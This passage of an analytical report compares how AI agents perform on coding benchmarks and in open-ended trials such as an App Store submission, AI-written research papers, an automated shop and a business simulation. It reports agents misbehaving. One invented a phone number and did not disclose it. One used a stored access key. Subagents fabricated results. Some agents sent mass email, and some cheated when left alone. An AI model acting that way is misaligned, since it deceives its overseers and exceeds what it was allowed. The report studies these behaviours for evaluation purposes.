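Several things could explain the gain besides a general skill learned from office work. The training tasks included work in a terminal, which coding also requires. During reinforcement learning, an attempt that met few of the requirements could still earn a reward of up to 0.4 for making tool calls, using several tools and finishing normally, so some of the improvement may come from a greater readiness to attempt tasks and see them through. Kimi K2.6's training almost certainly included a lot of code, so its rollouts may have passed on careful habits learned from programming. Mehta and colleagues did not test the two training stages separately, and they ran the experiment only once. They also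 work for Surge AI, which benefits if customers believe that its data teaches general skills.

An earlier study from the same company, *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), trained a model in a simulated customer-support operation. The model gained 11.4 points on held-out tasks from the simulation and 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks of tool use. These gains fit the later result, but the study didn't include software work.

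### Why the training results differ

Differences in how the researchers tested their models probably explain much of the disagreement. All of the outside benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues used involve calling tools or functions, and most require many steps, so a model that has learned to check its work can do so. The Django tests allowed only a single reply, which left no opportunity for checking.

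The training data also differed. Most of the seven bug-fixing models had seen thousands of variations on one job: reading an issue, finding the code and submitting a patch. A habit that works only for that job would still have raised their training scores. The office work covered 27 categories, so a shortcut specific to one tool would have helped on only a few tasks. But what the tasks demand of a model may matter more than how varied they look. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* found that models generalized better from training environments where they had to process a lot of information at each step and plan long sequences of actions. Training on a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid carried over to other domains better than training on simulated web shopping.

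The size and age of the models may also matter. The seven bug-fixing models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and most started from models of the Qwen2.5 generation. The office-trained model is newer and has 122 billion parameters, so it may have had more general skill for the training to bring out. The training method may matter too. DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning, was the only one of the seven that improved on three of the four other tests, but it also started from a different model.

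Transfer may also be stronger in one direction than the other. Office tasks may teach a model to respect loosely stated requirements, which is useful in code, while bug fixing may teach it to rely on tests, which are of little use in writing a fair refund policy. A better experiment would train one copy of a model on code and another on office work, then test both copies on both kinds of task with the same tools.

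### Time horizons in other domains

METR's time horizons offer another comparison because they express performance in human working time. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. As of early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, so an agent with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of only one to two and a half minutes there.

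The horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter than the one for software but was growing about as fast. At one doubling every four months, a 50-fold increase takes about 5.6 doublings, or just under two years, which matches METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. The horizon for self-driving doubled more slowly, about every 20 months.

Poor visual perception explains part of the gap. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark of computer-use tasks, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures examined. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of each web page as text, so accurate clicking alone would not have closed the gap.

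The figures for computer use are also rougher than those for software. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that the odds of failure grow with task length at the same rate as in its own software tasks, by a factor of about 1.8 per doubling. Epoch AI's essay on ten-minute tasks gives a median human time of about 112 seconds for OSWorld and a best score of 42.5% in 2025. If every task took exactly 112 seconds, that score would imply a horizon of about 79 seconds, and a score of 85% would imply about 14 minutes, even though every task would still take less than two minutes. Once agents do well on a benchmark of short tasks, their estimated horizon depends mostly on the assumed rate.

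A high OSWorld score would be weak evidence that an agent can do long stretches of office work. Epoch AI found that most of the benchmark's tasks are simple by human standards and are typically a small part of a larger activity. All the tasks run on Linux with popular open-source programs, whereas most companies use other software.

In some domains, a time horizon makes no sense. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On another video benchmark, METR found no clear link between success and the length of the relevant footage. A question about a long film may depend on only two scenes.

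Epoch AI's essay uses chess as an extreme case: if researchers had measured time horizons in chess in the early 1990s, they might have concluded that computers could do hours or days of human work. Chess programs were very strong, but their skill was useless for anything else. Language models are far more general, so the comparison overstates the problem. METR's figures are more than a year old, and absolute horizons have grown a great deal since. But METR still expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's comparison also left out the main skills of management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

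### When a coding score predicts other scores

A company choosing a model for office work may have only coding scores to go by. Suppose it finds twelve models that have been through both kinds of test. In this invented example, each cell gives a model's coding score followed by its office score:

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 | 35, 15 | 35, 25 |
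| 2025 | 45, 35 | 45, 45 | 55, 35 | 55, 45 |
| 2026 | 65, 55 | 65, 65 | 75, 55 | 75, 65 |

Across all twelve models, the correlation between coding and office-work scores is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. But among models from the same year, it is zero. For example, the 2026 models that scored 65 on coding average 60 on office work, and so do those that scored 75. The overall correlation is high only because newer models are better at both.

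A partial correlation removes the influence of a third quantity, here the general ability of each year's models. If C is the coding score, O the office score and G general ability,

partial correlation = (r_CO − r_CG × r_OG) / √((1 − r_CG²)(1 − r_OG²)).

In the example, each score correlates at 0.956 with general ability. The product of these two correlations, 0.956 × 0.956 = 0.914, equals the correlation between the two scores, so the partial correlation is zero.

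Coding scores would correctly predict that the 2026 models are better at office work than the 2024 models, but they would not help anyone choose among the 2026 models. However, if training on code is part of what makes newer models better at everything, controlling for general ability can hide that benefit.

Real benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. A coding score therefore predicts another coding score only slightly better than it predicts a score in a different field. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations just as it did in the invented example.

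The samples are also small. Epoch AI required each pair of benchmarks to have at least five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.8 or higher about one time in 15. The medians are more reliable because they summarize many pairs, but the correlation for any single pair may mean little.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) assembled results for 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Among eight of the benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive. Psychologists find the same pattern in human test scores and often explain it with a general factor of intelligence. But people who take an intelligence test usually belong to one population, whereas these models were released between 2019 and 2025, when scores on nearly everything were rising.

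A ranking can be unreliable when the models are closer together. In tests by Shibaev and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified and an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 7.0%, but the older model was better at completing methods, with 60.2% against 43.5%. When Soni and colleagues replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, their agent's score rose by 3.1 percentage points on the coding tasks and 2.3 on the tasks at the simulated company, but did not change on GAIA.

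Researchers can use principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences between models, to check whether models differ in anything besides general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large dimension and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and perhaps mathematics, which Epoch AI associates with Anthropic's Claude models. The Agent Company is first in the list of benchmarks that define this second dimension.

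This second dimension is uncorrelated with general ability by construction. If it is real, agentic tasks have something in common besides general ability, and an agent's results on one of them would help predict its results on another. But the dimension may reflect one company's training choices more than a skill that carries over from code.

Other analyses have found different numbers of dimensions. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found a single factor and another found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The blog attributes the difference to changes in the models tested and to benchmark sets that cover too few kinds of task. Narrow coverage also limits any forecast about office work, because an analysis can find a separate dimension only for skills that its benchmarks test.

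## How agents perform in open-ended settings

The most direct way to learn how an agent handles open-ended work is to give it such work and observe what it does, which Kapoor and colleagues call an open-world evaluation. It usually consists of one or a few tasks that would each take a person days or weeks, and the agent often deals with live websites, real customers or outside reviewers. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, but they record when and why. The main result is an account of what the agent did, based on a close reading of its logs, rather than a score.

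An evaluation can qualify without having all of these features. The C compiler project's agents worked without internet access, but the project qualifies because it was a single long task that a person monitored and described in detail.

### What a single run can show

A benchmark may understate what an agent can do because of rate limits and small budgets, and also because it reports an average. The best an agent can do with a large budget and a little help is more useful as an early warning of a new ability.

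Benchmarks can also overstate a model's usefulness by rewarding habits that are harmful in practice. A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice medical question will score higher than one that admits it doesn't know, but a doctor would be worse off relying on the model that guesses.

An open-world evaluation avoids some of these problems but is a poor measure of reliability. A success shows that an agent can do the task under the experiment's conditions, but an agent that fails four times in five may still succeed on its only attempt. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against using such evaluations to rank agents, because results can vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents.

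### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues' App Store experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that can control a browser and keep an agent running for days. The agent had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model use, and the team did two dry runs that stopped before submitting anything to Apple. The team judged success mainly by whether the app was published. They also counted interventions, and told the agent that it would be judged on the avoidable ones.

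The agent submitted its breathing-exercise app after about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later, but people intervened five times during the run. Four interventions had nothing to do with the agent's ability: Apple's software blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs such as two-factor login, a person had to approve the public release, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth, which was avoidable, came when the agent could not find login details it had received earlier and a team member suggested using them again. The agent then found a stored access key and used that instead of logging in.

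Development and submission cost about $25. Checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975, because the team had set the harness to wake the agent every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty. The checks cost $35 an hour at first, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its daily notes, and the cost fell to $3 an hour. The total of about $1,000 therefore mostly reflects the harness settings, and different settings could have made the run much cheaper.

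The agent found writing the code easier than keeping track of its own situation over a long run. It had trouble with the login details because it lost track, and it recovered as soon as someone prompted it.

The agent was not candid about the phone number it invented. It took the number from a range reserved for fiction, although it asked for help with its login details in the same run. The warning about avoidable interventions may have encouraged it to invent a number rather than ask for one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team discovered the fake number only by reading the logs.

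The agent also showed poor judgement about when its work was good enough. It submitted the app with the useless sound switch and an App Store image that had visible formatting errors. Apple's approval is therefore weak evidence of quality. Apple raised no substantive objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it. A spammer would need to set up such a system only once to submit many apps.

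### Two research questions and their original authors

An app is either in the store or not, but experts have to judge whether a research paper has found something worth knowing. To test agents on such work, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The paper's own authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's answer.

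They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was about whether changes to a language model's weights could be used to measure and control its "persona", meaning stable habits such as formality or caution. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. When new data differ from the old, these models can become less accurate without anyone noticing. The task was to design an alarm that responds only to harmful changes, without knowing the right answers.

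Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own model use, and a separate budget for experiments on graphics processors. The authors then reviewed the papers as they would a conference submission:

| | Persona paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
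| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and got outside reviews of their drafts by email. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. The only technical problem the agents could not solve was a bug in OpenClaw. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators what would go wrong, and nine of eleven expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve.

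People intervened only to work around the OpenClaw bug, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. None of this help was specific to either research question.

#### Why the authors rejected the papers

In the persona paper, the agent picked five traits by hand without a principled reason. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so the results may have shown little more than that the model had learned the vocabulary. The paper also acknowledged that its method was no better than an existing one at equal capacity, so the reviewer questioned the method's purpose.

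In the alarm paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent then proposed an alarm that ignored the model's internals and, according to Nguyen, largely repeated earlier work. This alarm would correctly rank a harmful change against a harmless one 76% of the time on artificial data but only 60% on real data, compared with 50% for guessing.

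Both reviewers thought the agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to their own early approaches. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no new ones after that, although it had more than 100 hours left.

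The agents received plenty of criticism while there was still time to act on it. They could send a draft to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools. (The subagent's verdicts are not proof that it could judge research, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate here.)

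The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, even though the agents' instructions included it.

The agents were more candid than in the App Store experiment. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look stronger. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time, as instructed.

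#### Other explanations for the rejections

The harness could have contributed to the poor results, since the OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the alarm run and five in the persona run, each with some loss of context. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better in finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and its paper made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the best one. Both agents failed to fit their plans to the resources they had, though they made opposite mistakes with their budgets.

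Two papers are also a small sample. The median estimate in a survey before the experiment was that an agent had a 30% chance of producing an acceptable paper. An agent with that chance would fail twice in a row 49% of the time (0.7²), so the two rejections alone are only weak evidence against the estimate. The low scores are stronger evidence against it, because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance.

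The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team released the reviews, and the logs from the one study that was already public, so that others could check the reviewers' judgement.

No human researcher attempted the same questions under the same limits. The original authors had far more time and computing power, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have written a better paper in six days. More resources might not have improved the agents' papers, though, since the reviewers objected mainly to the reasoning and choice of data. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have led the alarm agent to make its sweeping negative claim.

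Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. *Transect* (2026), a paper by other researchers on how to keep long agent runs inspectable, uses the existing data from the shadow evaluations as its case study.

Agents do much better at research when they can measure their progress with a number. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust the training program of a small language model, testing each change for five minutes. Over two days, the agent cut the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%, according to Kapoor and colleagues' survey of such projects. It could try many changes and keep those that helped, without having to decide what was worth finding out. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory may be able to speed up much of its research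 this way, even if agents cannot yet write a good paper by themselves.

### Shops, villages and paid work

An agent running a business also has a measurable goal, profit, but profit depends on what other people do. In Project Vend, which began in June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small automated shop in Anthropic's office. For several weeks, the agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers while people monitored it. It lost a substantial amount of money because it planned poorly, invented facts and gave excessive discounts.

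A second phase later in 2025 used newer models in several locations and reached a weekly profit. But Wall Street Journal journalists who tested the agent talked it into giving away stock. Kapoor and colleagues' survey describes both phases but doesn't separate the improvement due to the models from the improvement due to changes in the setup. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a real shop, with instructions to hire staff, design the brand and make a profit.

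AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, gives agents looser goals. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue aims such as raising money for charity or organizing an event. People mostly just set up the project, which costs about $50,000 a year. The agents often invented facts, repeated steps without making progress and got stuck on ordinary graphical interfaces, and they once tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The models of late 2025 were noticeably better and could sustain work over several weeks. Because the project has no fixed standard of success, it is more useful for discovering how agents fail than for measuring how often they do.

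Freelance work has a clearer standard, which is whether the client would accept the result. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, gives agents the briefs and files from projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. That result predates the current generation of models, so it is a baseline for later comparisons and weak evidence of what agents can do now.

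Agents have higher success rates on newer tests of everyday and professional work, but these tests use different tasks. ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, has 100 everyday tasks with short instructions and untidy collections of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and calendar files. Agents with leading models completed six in ten of them on average, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*. Agents completed only about one in four assignments that UC Berkeley researchers collected from working professionals, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. The gap could come from harder tasks, stricter grading or different models, so the two figures don't show a trend.

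CEO-Bench, a simulation by researchers at Princeton, comes closest to isolating business judgement from coding. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes how an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with a million dollars and no customers, and goes bankrupt if its balance drops below zero. The agent works by writing code and querying a database, so a coding model should be able to use the tools well. But it cannot see how satisfied its customers are, and has to infer this from complaints and cancellations. The company pays its costs immediately, while a mistake may take weeks to show up in lost customers.

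Most models bankrupted the simulated company, and a simple set of fixed rules with no AI beat nearly all of them. The people who wrote the rules presumably knew how the simulation worked, which would have been a considerable advantage. Even so, being able to write the queries was not enough to run the company well.

### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent in a series of small game-like environments without instructions. The agent must learn what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

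On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which works the same way for every provider's models. The foundation used a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context to get the higher score.

The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, because it doesn't depend on special support from one company. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do when its context is managed as OpenAI intended. The difference between the two doesn't show progress over time, and the 99.9% isn't comparable to another model's score in the standard harness.

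The 37-point gap is far larger than the differences Liu and Han found between harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, which were usually 3 points or less. This is likely because an agent in an unfamiliar game has to remember what it has tried and learned, whereas an agent fixing a bug can reread the code. If so, some apparent failures of discovery are really failures of memory, which a better harness can fix.

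The harness may also explain the rejected research papers, particularly since the OpenClaw agents lost context at every restart. The agent in Codex wrote a poor paper even with its provider's own harness, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because that agent used an older model than Astra.

Even a score of 99.9% does not show how well Astra would do at research or business. Agents are not told the goals of the benchmark's environments, but every action gets an immediate response and there is a definite winning state. OpenAI calls the benchmark saturated, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

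### What the successes have in common

| Case | Goal | Feedback | Can the agent undo mistakes? | Visual interaction | Other people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | Clear | Quick from the tools, ten days from Apple | Mostly, until release | Forms and dialogs | Apple's reviewers | Published, with defects |
| Research papers | Vague | Quick, from AI reviewers | Yes | Little | None during the work | Both rejected |
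| Project Vend | Clear | Sales and customers' reactions | Often not | Little | Customers, some of them manipulative | Losses, then a weekly profit |
| AI Village | Broad | Often slow or missing | Not once an email is sent | A great deal | Members of the public | Mixed, improving in late 2025 |
| CEO-Bench | Clear | Delayed by weeks | No | None | Simulated customers | Most went bankrupt |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Hidden | Immediate | Yes | Simple grids | None | 62.7% or 99.9% (Astra) |

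Whether an agent got quick, dependable feedback fits the results better than whether it had a clear goal. Astra in ARC-AGI-3 and Karpathy's agent both learned almost immediately whether a step had helped, while the agents in CEO-Bench often had to wait weeks. Most models went bankrupt in CEO-Bench even though their goal was clear, and Astra did well in games whose goals it had to discover.

The research papers show that quick feedback isn't always enough. The agents learned within hours that their drafts were inadequate, and they could have started again at any time. But they had to decide which of many criticisms was fatal and think of a different approach, with no failing test to help them do either.

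Visual interfaces still cause agents trouble, but less consistently than before. The App Store agent switched between typed commands and simulated mouse clicks without much difficulty. But in February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave agents three tasks from his own job, and they had trouble with basic steps such as moving a formatted article from Google Docs to a website.

Other people create difficulties for agents that rarely arise in bug fixing. In Project Vend, for example, journalists tried to talk the agent into discounts. The only outsiders in the App Store experiment were Apple's reviewers, and they asked for nothing that tested the agent's social skills.

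These comparisons are rough because the cases differ in much more than the features in the table. The models range from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra, and agents improved at almost everything over that period, so differences between the models may explain an early failure in a shop and a late success in a game better than differences between the settings do. The amount of human help also varied. In one experiment from March 2026, Claude Code and Codex tried to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both cheated when left alone, but Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it.

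To find out which features matter, researchers would have to change them one at a time while keeping the model and harness the same. For example, they could run CEO-Bench with customer satisfaction visible, or restart a research agent from scratch after its first bad review. If the restarted agent wrote a much better paper, its main problem would be recognizing when to give up on an idea, whereas another poor paper would more likely mean a problem with how it chooses and tests ideas.
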